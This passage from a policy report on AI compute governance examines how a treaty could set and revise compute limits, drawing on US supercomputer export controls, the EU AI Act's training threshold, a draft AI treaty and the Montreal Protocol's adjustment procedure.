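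So the rule provides no evidence on whether companies would have respected the ceilings, rushed to use up the quotas or smuggled chips past them. Even if it had run for three years, it would have revealed little about how owners react to cuts, because its ceilings rose. It does show how officials can turn a forecast into legal limits for specific dates. But it weakens the claim that schedules are predictable, because a "three-year roadmap" lasted four months. One government could cancel the rule alone. A treaty would be harder to undo, but a party could still withdraw.

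### Why fix the dates at all

A schedule's main advantage is political. The parties negotiate once, and every later cut happens unless they agree to stop it, as with the Montreal Protocol's phase-down of ozone-depleting chemicals. If each cut needed fresh agreement, any party with a veto could keep the old cap by doing nothing, and that cap would allow more computation every year as hardware improved. A schedule also removes the incentive to distort measurements of efficiency, since the caps don't depend on them. A company planning a data center can also see how much power the site may use in its fifth year.

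The cuts most affect owners who don't upgrade their chips. A 100 MW hall full of H100s can do as much computation in year five as on its first day, yet under a 1.4 schedule its owner must switch off 29% of the chips after one year and 81% after five. At CSIS's estimate of about $25,000 per H100, the first cut would idle roughly $700 million of hardware in a hall of 100,000 chips. Owners could avoid this only by constantly buying the newest chips, and a party without access to those chips would lose computing power.

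Grandfathering, which exempts equipment installed before a certain date, would solve this problem but could easily undermine the cap. The exemption does no harm if the exempt equipment uses up the party's whole allowance, because the old hall never exceeds the computation the treaty originally permitted. If the party also gets the current allowance of 19 MW for new chips, its total computation doubles, because those chips can do as much as the entire old hall. If the owner refills the old hall with new chips and keeps the exemption, that hall alone reaches 5.4 times the original computation. Inspectors would therefore have to check that an exempt hall still contained its original chips.

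A fairer version would count old chips at less than their actual power use, so that a megawatt of H100s would count as 0.19 MW after five years. An owner could then replace them gradually. But like a separate index for each party, this version would need a chip inventory detailed enough to make a cap in megawatts unnecessary.

### Buying before the deadline

An exemption also gives parties a reason to install hardware early. A party that used only 60 MW of a 100 MW cap could fill the other 40 MW before the first cut and keep running that hardware afterward. Without an exemption, buying early makes less sense, because the owner would soon have to switch the hardware off. Some owners might still buy early, betting that no government would make them idle billions of dollars of equipment, and the more they bought, the harder it would be for governments to go ahead with the cut.

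The remedy is a cutoff date that falls before anyone can react, ideally before the parties publish the text. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried something close to this. Exporters didn't have to comply until May 15, but the bureau said it would count shipments against country quotas from January 13, the day the rule took effect. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a web page for exporters, gave an earlier date, January 1. However, according to the rule's preamble, the bureau would track how much of its quota each country had used by adding up licensed chips. Shipments to many countries needed no licence before May 15, so it is unclear whether a rushed shipment to one of them would have counted.

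The country quota gave exporters another reason to hurry, because all those without validated status drew on the same total. As Heim pointed out, if Amazon's cloud business came first, it would use part of the allowance that everyone else needed. To limit hoarding, the bureau required a real purchase order with each application and generally made licences valid for one year. Goods caught by the change could proceed under the old rules only if they were already on their way to an export port on May 15, under actual orders, and arrived by June 16. A treaty could copy these provisions almost unchanged.

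It would be harder to stop parties from doing the computation early. A developer who expects a cut in the threshold can finish a large training run the week before, and the model remains useful after the chips are switched off. The AI Futures Project raises a related problem, that companies might generate data during a pause on training and train on it later. If the schedule matches efficiency growth, parties gain little by computing early. The danger is greatest with a large cut every second year, because new chips may go on sale months before the cut and everyone knows its date.

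### Correcting a schedule that drifts

A treaty could keep the schedule but have the parties compare it with measured efficiency every year, correcting the cap only when permitted computation has moved too far from its original level. Suppose the parties tolerate a deviation of 20% in either direction and assume that efficiency grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. If it grows by 1.6 instead, permitted computation is 31% too high after two years, which triggers a correction. If it grows by 1.3, the shortfall doesn't pass 20% until the fourth year. The correction resets the cap to return permitted computation to its original level, and the parties replace the assumed growth rate with a better estimate.

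The band should be narrower above the target than below it if excess computing power is the greater danger. With an upper limit of 10%, growth by a factor of 1.6 a year would trigger a correction after one year, when the excess was 14%. The parties would also have to agree in advance on the number format used to measure speed. Otherwise, after two years of progress like that from the H100 to Rubin, one party could cite 16-bit speeds to argue that the cap was 14% too tight, while another could cite 8-bit speeds to argue that it was 31% too loose.

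More frequent correction would reduce the error further. Each year the treaty could take the latest measured efficiency and forecast only one year ahead. An assumption of 1.4 would then never produce an excess above 14% in the fast case or a shortfall above 7% in the slow one. But owners would know little about the cap beyond the next year, and every annual measurement would be worth disputing. A band is probably the better compromise because it preserves the published dates in most years.

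An expiry date limits how long an error can compound. In the fast case, a three-year schedule ends with an excess of 49%, while a ten-year schedule ends with 280%. But the parties may fail to agree on a new schedule. If the cap then lapses, a party that dislikes it can end it by refusing a new one. If the last number stays in force, the cap starts loosening at the full rate of efficiency growth, which also rewards refusal. The safest default is to continue the cuts at the old rate, with the correction band still in force, until the parties agree on something else, because a party that wants a looser cap then has to negotiate for it.

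## How the United States revised its supercomputer export thresholds

A treaty could also leave it to officials to revise the threshold as hardware improves. The United States did this with its limits on supercomputer exports, the longest-running case of a computing threshold that hardware kept overtaking. Between 1991 and 2002, the limit for sales to countries such as China rose almost a thousandfold.

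### From a list of machines to MTOPS

In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. American officials worried that other countries would use the machines to design nuclear weapons, break codes or hunt submarines. The two governments at first kept a list of the ten or so fastest models and added any new computer above 100 million FLOP/s, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study of these controls (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). The governments didn't publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a public definition of a supercomputer, with a threshold of 160 million FLOP/s, the peak speed of the Cray-1.

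In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a threshold based on a new measure, composite theoretical performance. It estimates how many million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) a computer can perform, based only on its hardware. The formula combines the speeds of the computer's arithmetic units, including those that handle whole numbers, and adjusts for the length of the numbers they process. The first threshold was 195 MTOPS.

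Within two years, the rules treated makers of ordinary workstations as supercomputer companies. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations exceeded it. The administration wanted a limit of 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500.

In January 1996 the government divided the world into four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 2, which included most of Latin America and Africa, needed them above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3, which had 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel, needed them above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 MTOPS for military ones. Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

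The double limit for tier 3 required exporters to judge whether a buyer was really civilian. After 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to export violations and paid an $8.5 million fine.

### The revisions

The table shows the tier 3 limit, which caused most of the disputes. The dates come mainly from Goodman and colleagues, McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), and the archived notices of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006). The last row comes from Visual Compliance (2011), a trade-compliance company. Where a change took effect in stages, the third column gives the last stage.

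| Decision | New limit | Fully in effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991, with Japan | 195 MTOPS | February 1992 | 8 months |
| December 1993, with Japan | 1,500 | February 1994 | 2 months |
| October 1995 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | January 1996 | 16 weeks |
| July 1999 (rule published in August) | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | January 23, 2000 | 206 days |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | August 14, 2000 | 195 days |
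| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | February 26, 2001 | 207 days |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | March 20, 2001 | 69 days |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | March 5, 2002 | 62 days |
| December 2002, international | 190,000, up from 28,000 | December 10, 2003 | 12 months |
| December 2005, international | 0.75 Weighted TeraFLOPS (new unit) | April 24, 2006 | over 4 months |
| December 2009, international | raised above 0.75 | June 24, 2011 | 18 months |

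The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, counted seven revisions from 1993 to January 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the limit rose nearly a thousandfold over eight years, which works out to a factor of about 2.4 a year. But those eight years begin just before the first increase, when the old limit was already out of date. Measured from 1991, when the two governments chose 195 MTOPS, the limit grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year.

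The growth was also uneven. The civilian limit rose by 17% a year from January 1996 to August 1999, then by a factor of 2.9 a year until March 2002. Hardware surely improved more evenly. Officials let the limit fall behind for three and a half years and then caught up. A promise in July 1999 to review the limit every six months helped them do so.

By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. That was 30 to 60 times the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer.

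### The report to Congress and the wait

Congress slowed the process in November 1997 with the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The government also had to check on each of these computers after delivery.

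The president could raise the notification level only by sending Congress a report and then waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold computers between the old and new levels, every military use buyers could make of such computers, and how those uses would affect American security. Moving a country out of tier 3 took 120 days.

The Bureau of Export Administration (2000), as the export agency was then called, explained in its October 2000 rule that the wait did not apply to the new licence limit of 28,000 MTOPS, which took effect immediately. The notification level stayed at 12,500 MTOPS until the following February. Until then, an exporter could sell China a 20,000 MTOPS computer without a licence but still had to give notice and allow ten days for objections.

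Congress then cut the wait to 60 days. McLoughlin and Fergusson say the wait had been 120 days, but the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* shows that it had been 180, and that the 120-day wait for moving countries remained. The notification level of 28,000, which the president had announced in August 2000, took effect on February 26, 2001. The next increase, to 85,000, replaced it only 22 days later because it had a 60-day wait.

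Similar waits would have a modest effect on a treaty's power cap. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, permitted computation rises by about 18% when a cut takes effect 180 days late, and by about 6% when it is 60 days late. The longest delays in the table had other causes. After the international decision of December 2009, the president took 14 months to report to Congress, and the rule followed more than four months later. An 18-month delay would let computation grow by two thirds under a power cap, and double under a plain chip count if speed per chip grows 1.6 times a year.

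### The international limit

The international decisions came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states (33 in 2002) that decides by consensus which civilian goods with military uses to control. It replaced CoCom, the committee through which Western allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom could block a member's export, but under Wassenaar each government makes its own licensing decisions and may allow a sale that another member has refused.

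This made it easy for the United States to move first. When it raised its tier 3 limit to 190,000 MTOPS in early 2002, the Wassenaar level was still 28,000. Commerce insisted it hadn't departed from the agreed level, because computers between the two figures remained on the control list and qualified for an exception. GAO replied that the practical effect was the same, since exporters no longer needed a licence, and that other members had complained.

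State Department officials feared that the American move would make later agreements harder to reach, but the other members adopted the 190,000 MTOPS limit within a year. According to Commerce, most of them wanted to stop controlling computers altogether, and the European Union had proposed abolishing the MTOPS limit. The United States had refused, partly because the 1998 act required it to use MTOPS.

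### The Stanford test

Goodman and colleagues wrote their 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments, which used it to set the limits of January 1996. They argued that export controls on computers make sense only under three conditions. Some uses that matter to national security must require a very fast computer, some country of concern must have the expertise to pursue those uses, and governments must be able to control the computers. The first and third conditions put bounds on the threshold:

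fastest computer that governments can't control < threshold < speed that sensitive uses need

The lower bound is the speed of the fastest Western computer too widespread to control, or of the fastest computer that countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. A computer is harder to control if it is small and cheap, if many distributors sell it, or if buyers can add processors themselves. The study put this bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and projected that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 before 2000.

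For the upper bound, the researchers asked people who did military computing what the smallest machine was that could do each job. One group of uses, in research and weapons development, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, in military operations such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000.

The viable range for a threshold in 1995 therefore ran from about 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS, and the researchers expected the lower bound to pass 7,000 within about two years. After that, a threshold could protect only the more demanding uses. The computing power each job requires also tends to fall, because better algorithms do the same work with less computation. A viable range will remain only if new and more demanding uses keep appearing.

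The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues has the same problem, because algorithmic progress pushes the threshold for its ban on training runs down towards the size of run that people can do on unmonitored chips.

Within the range, a government that wants to control everything it can should set the threshold near the lower bound. One that also cares about trade can set it just below what the least demanding sensitive use requires, since controlling slower machines would reduce sales without improving security. The 1996 civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS followed the second approach. The military limit of 2,000 MTOPS was well below the lower bound, so by the study's reasoning it was unenforceable from the start.

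### The dispute over evidence

Officials couldn't explain to GAO where the 2,000 figure came from. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) also criticises the Stanford study. The study had called computers uncontrollable without measuring what control would cost, and it gave only a wide range, from 200 to several thousand units, for when a model becomes hard to track. It hadn't assessed what countries of concern could do with the machines. Its main author said this was because the government didn't have the data. GAO found few foreign suppliers, most of them in countries with controls like America's, and concluded that tier 3 buyers couldn't readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions.

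Commerce replied that the availability of foreign computers was a Cold War concept that made little sense in a global market, and that a lack of computers was not holding back other countries' weapons programmes. The Defense Department said the Stanford study was one of many sources behind the decision. Commerce approved 395 licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997.

Two years later, GAO accepted much of the government's case. Its *Export Controls* (2000) calls the controls ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. A Commerce advisory committee had reported in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the civilian limit then. But GAO still objected to how the president justified each increase. A 1998 follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security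 Applications, and Export Control Policy*, had listed 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's August 2000 report covered 22 uses and didn't explain how any of them would affect American security.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 had the weakest justification. An industry coalition had asked for a higher limit in August 2001, and company representatives told officials that servers running at about 190,000 MTOPS, each with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, would flood the market early in 2002. They warned that without a higher limit, foreign competitors would take the Chinese market. The president's report named ten companies that would make such servers. GAO contacted all ten in the spring and found that only Unisys was making one. Japan, the other leading exporter, had sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India in 2001. Defense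 officials said that the market and their view of what they could control, rather than the computers' military uses, had determined the new limit.

The Commerce Department conceded that the market might have grown more slowly than expected but argued that clusters had made the old limit pointless, quoting a GAO finding from 2000. The State Department agreed that the analysis had gaps but still thought governments could no longer control fast computers, and pointed out that U.S. nuclear weapons laboratories were themselves moving to clusters. GAO answered that clusters were slower and harder to run than a single large machine, so a limit still hindered countries that had to build them.

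GAO was right about the quality of the analysis, and the failed forecast shows the risk of basing a limit on predictions from companies that profit from a higher one. But GAO didn't show that a limit of 85,000 MTOPS would have prevented many sensitive uses. By its own figures, computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's needs. GAO took this as a reason to study the danger before releasing such machines. The 98% figure is also evidence that very few sensitive uses remained above any limit the government could enforce. If so, the Stanford test was barely met.

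### Indexes that the government considered

Experts had also suggested ways to adjust the limit automatically, and GAO collected them in 2000. One was to count processors, for instance by requiring a licence for any computer with eight or more. Nobody would have to update such a rule, because the permitted speed would rise as processors got faster. But the industry had no agreed definition of a processor, and special designs would have needed exceptions. Commerce's advisers also considered a power measure, watts per MTOPS relative to the size of the computer's case. They rejected it because two equally fast machines could get different scores if their cases, power supplies or disk drives differed.

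Another proposal was to base the threshold on the Top500, a twice-yearly public ranking of the world's fastest computers. A computer would need an export licence if it was fast enough to make the list, or to reach some higher rank. Supporters liked that the ranking used a public benchmark and wouldn't jump when one or two new chips came out.

Sandia National Laboratory worked out a procedure based on sales. Every six months, or when industry asked, the Commerce Secretary would identify the American processors that had entered mass production in the previous 180 days, and would have 30 days to decide. The export limit would be a fixed multiple of one such processor's speed. A government official objected that the procedure had nothing to do with national security, and other experts doubted that the sales data would be reliable.

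The objection about security would matter less for a treaty, which could use the same procedure in reverse and lower a power cap whenever a more efficient chip entered mass production. A chip might then be on sale for up to seven months before the cap changed. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, a seven-month delay would allow about a fifth more computing power than intended.

### Replacing the unit

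The government kept setting the limits by hand but eventually replaced MTOPS. In its April 2006 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) gave two main reasons for the change. MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to perform in large quantities for sound and video, so it overstated their usefulness for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. It also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and which the government considered more important for national security.

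The new unit, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, and gives each type of processor a weight:

APP = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

The result is in Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT) when speeds are measured in trillions of operations per second. A vector machine reaches the limit of 0.75 WT at 0.83 trillion operations per second, while a cluster of ordinary processors reaches it at 2.5 trillion. The bureau called the 0.3 weight for ordinary processors a rough approximation, based on how the two types compared across a range of real applications. It chose 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters on the Top500 list already showed comparable computing power.

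In 2002 the State Department dismissed a similar unit, adjusted gigaflops, as no better than MTOPS and unacceptable to Wassenaar members. Three years later those members agreed to the new formula. It suited weapons simulation, which needs high-precision numbers, but it would measure AI chips poorly because it ignores the low-precision formats used in AI training. The chip rules since 2022 count those formats through TPP. Officials need to know which use they want to prevent before they can choose a sensible unit, and they may have to change the unit when that use changes.

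Officials also had to convert every other limit in the regulations to the new unit. For some limits, they found a chip whose MTOPS rating matched the old figure, calculated its rating under the new formula and rounded up. The lowest limit, 6 MTOPS, or about the speed of an Intel 386, became 0.00001 WT. Officials also found that a rule on processing licences still used a figure of 500 MTOPS, which their predecessors had repeatedly overlooked when raising the main limit. A treaty could avoid such oversights by stating its threshold once and having every other clause refer to it.

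### Following the market or holding it back

No decision in the table lowered the limit. American officials wanted to allow as many computer sales as they safely could, and the Commerce Department said it aimed to set limits just above what buyers of concern could already get elsewhere. A treaty cap, by contrast, is meant to stop permitted computation from rising with the market. The American experience therefore can't show whether governments would keep lowering a cap in megawatts every year.

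The MTOPS limit became stricter when officials left it alone, because it covered more ordinary computers each year, and companies that were losing sales demanded a change. A power cap becomes looser if left alone, because more efficient hardware can do more computation under it each year, and the companies it covers have strong reason not to ask for a change. With efficiency growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, a gap as long as the one between the 1996 and 1999 revisions would let permitted computation more than triple.

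The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is a closer parallel because it is also a fixed level of performance. If speed per chip grows 1.6 times a year, a single leading chip will match sixteen H100s about six years after the H100 came out, and cheaper hardware will later do the same. The parties should expect chipmakers to ask for a higher limit then, with much the same arguments that computer makers used in the 1990s, but raising it would defeat the treaty's purpose.

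Unlike the Commerce Department, however, the parties could slow the spread of fast hardware. By 2000, computer companies expected to make tens of thousands of new processors each month, and officials could only raise the limit to stay above whatever had become common. AI chips come from a few factories, and a treaty that tracked and restricted their production could keep the lower bound of the Stanford test from rising as quickly.

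## Who may change the number: the EU AI Act, draft treaties and the Montreal Protocol

An index or a schedule can move a threshold without anyone's approval, but someone still has to correct bad forecasts, rate new chips and respond to better training methods. A treaty would need a review body for this, with the power to propose or make changes to a threshold.

How well such a body can keep up with hardware depends on who proposes a change, who decides on it, how soon it takes effect, and which number applies if there is no agreement. Rival governments will often fail to agree, so this default number may matter more than the rest of the procedure.

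### The European Union's threshold

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. A developer can argue to the European Commission, the EU's executive, that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

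The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's threshold without new legislation. *Article 51* (European Commission, official text as of July 27, 2026) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Paragraph 3 gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments that could make this necessary.

The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers lent by the EU's two legislative bodies, the Parliament and the Council of member states. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the Parliament and the Council each have three months to object after the Commission notifies them, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from one stops the act, but neither can rewrite it. Under the EU's general rules, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members to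 object and the Council needs a qualified majority, so a single government can't block a change. If both announce early that they won't object, the new number can take effect sooner.

The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. Otherwise the power lasts for five years from August 1, 2024, and renews automatically for another five unless either of them objects at least three months before the end. Renewing the power does not change the threshold itself.

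### What hardware efficiency has to do with a FLOP total

A limit on total FLOP does not itself need correcting for hardware efficiency, but better chips make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cheaper. At 8-bit precision and 40% of rated speed, finishing such a run in 90 days would take about 1,600 H100s or about 180 Rubins, which fit in three racks.

Article 51(3) doesn't specify which way the threshold should move, and its two examples can point in opposite directions. Cheaper computation lets more companies exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to supervise only the leaders. But if the aim is to supervise every model with a given capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can use them to train models below the threshold that once would have needed more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act seems to support raising it, because it defines high-impact capabilities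 as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and that standard rises as those models improve.

The number of models above the threshold is uncertain, since many developers don't disclose how much computation they use. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but that count is out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts a total of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either supervise many models or raise their thresholds over time.

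### Why the European number hasn't moved

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

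The Commission had technical advice. Its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), coordinated a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025, and one of their six reports dealt with training compute thresholds. In February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months.

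Legislators then had a chance to change the number themselves. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules, amended dozens of provisions of the AI Act, but not Article 51. It changed Article 97 only to add two unrelated powers, and kept the original terms and starting date of the Commission's power over the threshold. The Commission had told member states in 2025 that it preferred to keep the threshold out of the package.

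The threshold was still 10²⁵ when the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). An outdated threshold is therefore costly for companies that cross it.

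The Commission, the only institution that can start the procedure, never proposed an update, so there was nothing to veto. Article 97 contains several safeguards against a change that goes too far, but the Act sets no date by which the Commission must decide whether a change is necessary. A full year passed between the calls for revision and the simplification law, which was enough time for a delegated act even if the Parliament or the Council had extended the objection period from three months to six.

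The delay does limited damage under the EU AI Act, because crossing the threshold triggers duties rather than a ban, and the Commission can deal with individual models. A treaty body might not have that discretion, so the treaty's drafters should give it both the power to change the threshold and a schedule for doing so.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions and recommend changes to the legislature. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify a definition and whether developers can tell before training that it will apply to them. The department cannot change the threshold itself, so it stays at 10²⁶ if the legislature ignores the recommendation. The yearly review at least makes the department consider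 whether the number still makes sense. The European procedure would be better with a yearly deadline too, and California's would be faster if the department's recommendation took effect unless the legislature rejected it.

### Thirty days in the draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the technical work to a Coalition Technical Body, headed by a Director-General. Political control belongs to an Executive Council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China. The technical body can test models trained within the limits to find out how capable models of a given size have become, and uses the results to propose new thresholds. The council must then approve any change by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

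The one exception is when waiting would create a security risk. The Director-General can then immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of the clusters that need monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change needs the council's approval to last beyond thirty days.

If the technical body discovered a training method that needed only a tenth of the usual computation, the Director-General could lower the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the same day, and developers would have to stop any larger run. If either government then refused to approve the new limit, the ban would return to 10²⁴ on the thirty-first day and developers could resume the runs they had stopped. Thirty days is very little time for two rival governments to settle a technical dispute. After the 2009 international decision on supercomputer exports, one government, the United States, took 18 months to put the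 new limit into effect.

The draft doesn't forbid the Director-General from reissuing an emergency change after it expires, so a temporary power could become permanent. The council can recall the Director-General, but if that decision also requires consensus, one government could protect an official whom the other wanted to remove. One article has the technical body propose non-urgent changes, while another lets it make them itself, subject to a veto. If a government neither approves nor objects, a change that needs its approval fails, but a change that stands unless vetoed takes effect.

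The inspectors' powers would reduce the harm from a deadlock over the ban. A government that thinks 10²⁴ FLOP has become too dangerous a limit can't lower it alone, but its inspectors can still refuse to approve individual runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They have no such control over runs below 10²² FLOP or on unmonitored chips, so the monitoring threshold and the 16-chip limit most need a working procedure for change. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the chip limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, a change that either government could block.

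States outside the council have almost no say. They can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment binds them once the council's members agree. A small council can act faster because each additional member would add another veto. But governments that can't vote on the limits may be less willing to enforce them at home.

### What happens if nobody agrees

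Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule partly because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. This argument works only if the permitted computation stays the same when nobody acts, which depends on the unit in which the limit is set. Suppose two governments have to agree on every change and fail to do so for five years, while efficiency grows by a factor of 1.4 a year and speed per chip by 1.6. A fixed power limit would then permit about 5.4 times as much computation as at the start, and a fixed chip-count limit about 10.5 times as much.

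| Limit | Permitted computation after five years of deadlock | Who has to ask for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of megawatts | 5.4 times the original | The party that wants to keep computation constant |
| Fixed number of chips | 10.5 times | The party that wants to keep computation constant |
| Fixed number of H100-equivalents | Unchanged | The party that wants more computation |
| Fixed total FLOP per training run | Unchanged | The party that wants more computation |

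Under a megawatt cap, a veto in effect loosens the limit, because hardware keeps getting more efficient. A government that wants more computing power can refuse every proposal and gain about 3% a month while talks continue. Under a limit in H100-equivalents, refusing gains it no extra computing power, so it has to make an offer. The choice of unit therefore affects the parties' bargaining power long after they sign the treaty.

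Algorithmic progress can continue under a limit in any of the table's units, so a party that wants more capable models can still benefit from deadlock. The benefit comes more slowly under a limit in FLOP or H100-equivalents than under a megawatt cap.

A megawatt cap can avoid the problem of hardware efficiency gains if it keeps falling on schedule until the parties agree otherwise. The Montreal Protocol, which controls ozone-depleting chemicals, is the oldest large treaty that works roughly this way.

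### How the Montreal Protocol changes its own numbers

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It combines a common unit, a schedule of cuts and a review body. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher calls it an interesting precedent, alongside the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

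The unit is based on ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne of a chemical does compared with a tonne of CFC-11, a gas once common in refrigeration and foam. Each country multiplies and adds:

calculated level = sum of (tonnes of each chemical × its ozone-depleting potential)

CFC-113, a solvent, has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.8, so a country with a limit of 1,000 weighted tonnes could use 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 or 1,250 tonnes of CFC-113. H100-equivalents likewise let an owner trade one kind of chip for another. The Protocol also sets separate limits for different groups of chemicals, so a country can't use more halon, a gas for fire extinguishers, by giving up some of its CFCs. Separate limits on arithmetic speed and memory in an AI treaty would similarly prevent owners from trading one for the other.

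The Montreal Protocol's original schedule required developed countries to freeze their CFC consumption at its 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years. Three expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. They report at least every four years but don't set the limits.

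The parties to the Montreal Protocol make the decision through a procedure called adjustment. Any proposal must reach them at least six months before the meeting that considers it. They try to reach consensus and can vote as a last resort. A vote needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries present and most of the others. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. It binds all of them, including any that voted against it, and national parliaments don't have to ratify it. The parties have always reached consensus, but the possibility of a vote still matters because a country that might lose one has more reason to compromise than a country with a veto.

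At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol used an adjustment to replace the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. If they had failed to agree at either meeting, the cuts already agreed would still have gone ahead.

Adjustments can change the ozone-depleting potentials and speed up the cuts, but adding new chemicals takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Amendments can also take much longer. The adjustment agreed at the London meeting took effect in March 1991, while an amendment from the same meeting, which added carbon tetrachloride and other chemicals, came into force in August 1992. Under a power cap, if efficiency grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, permitted computation would rise by about 25% between the meeting and the first date, and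 would double by the second.

An AI treaty could divide changes into adjustments and amendments in the same way. Lowering a cap or rating a new chip would be an adjustment, since the parties have already accepted a limit on that activity. Extending a treaty on training to cover inference would be an amendment. The parties to the Montreal Protocol made this kind of change in 2016, when they agreed in Kigali to phase down HFCs, which warm the climate but do little harm to ozone. They had to weight these gases by warming effect rather than by ozone depletion, and countries had to ratify the change.

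Even an adjustment that is binding under international law may need domestic legislation to take effect within a country. The US Clean Air Act requires regulators to speed up American cuts if the parties tighten the Protocol's schedule, and where the Act and the Protocol conflict, the stricter rule applies. But in 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the parties, on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, weren't law that American courts could enforce. An AI treaty would be safer if each party's own legislation made new thresholds apply automatically.

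### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference is that a tonne of CFC-11 did as much damage in 1996 as in 1986, while a megawatt supports more computation as chips become more efficient. A fixed limit in tonnes therefore held the damage constant without any action by the parties, who changed the numbers to reduce it faster. A treaty with a megawatt cap would have to keep lowering the cap just to hold computing capacity constant.

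The Montreal Protocol's timetable is also too slow for an AI treaty. If the panels reported every four years and a megawatt cap stayed fixed between reports, permitted computation would nearly quadruple in that time. A single adjustment takes about a year from proposal to effect, which is long enough for permitted computation to grow by 40%. An AI treaty would need efficiency measurements at least once a year and a much shorter notice period.

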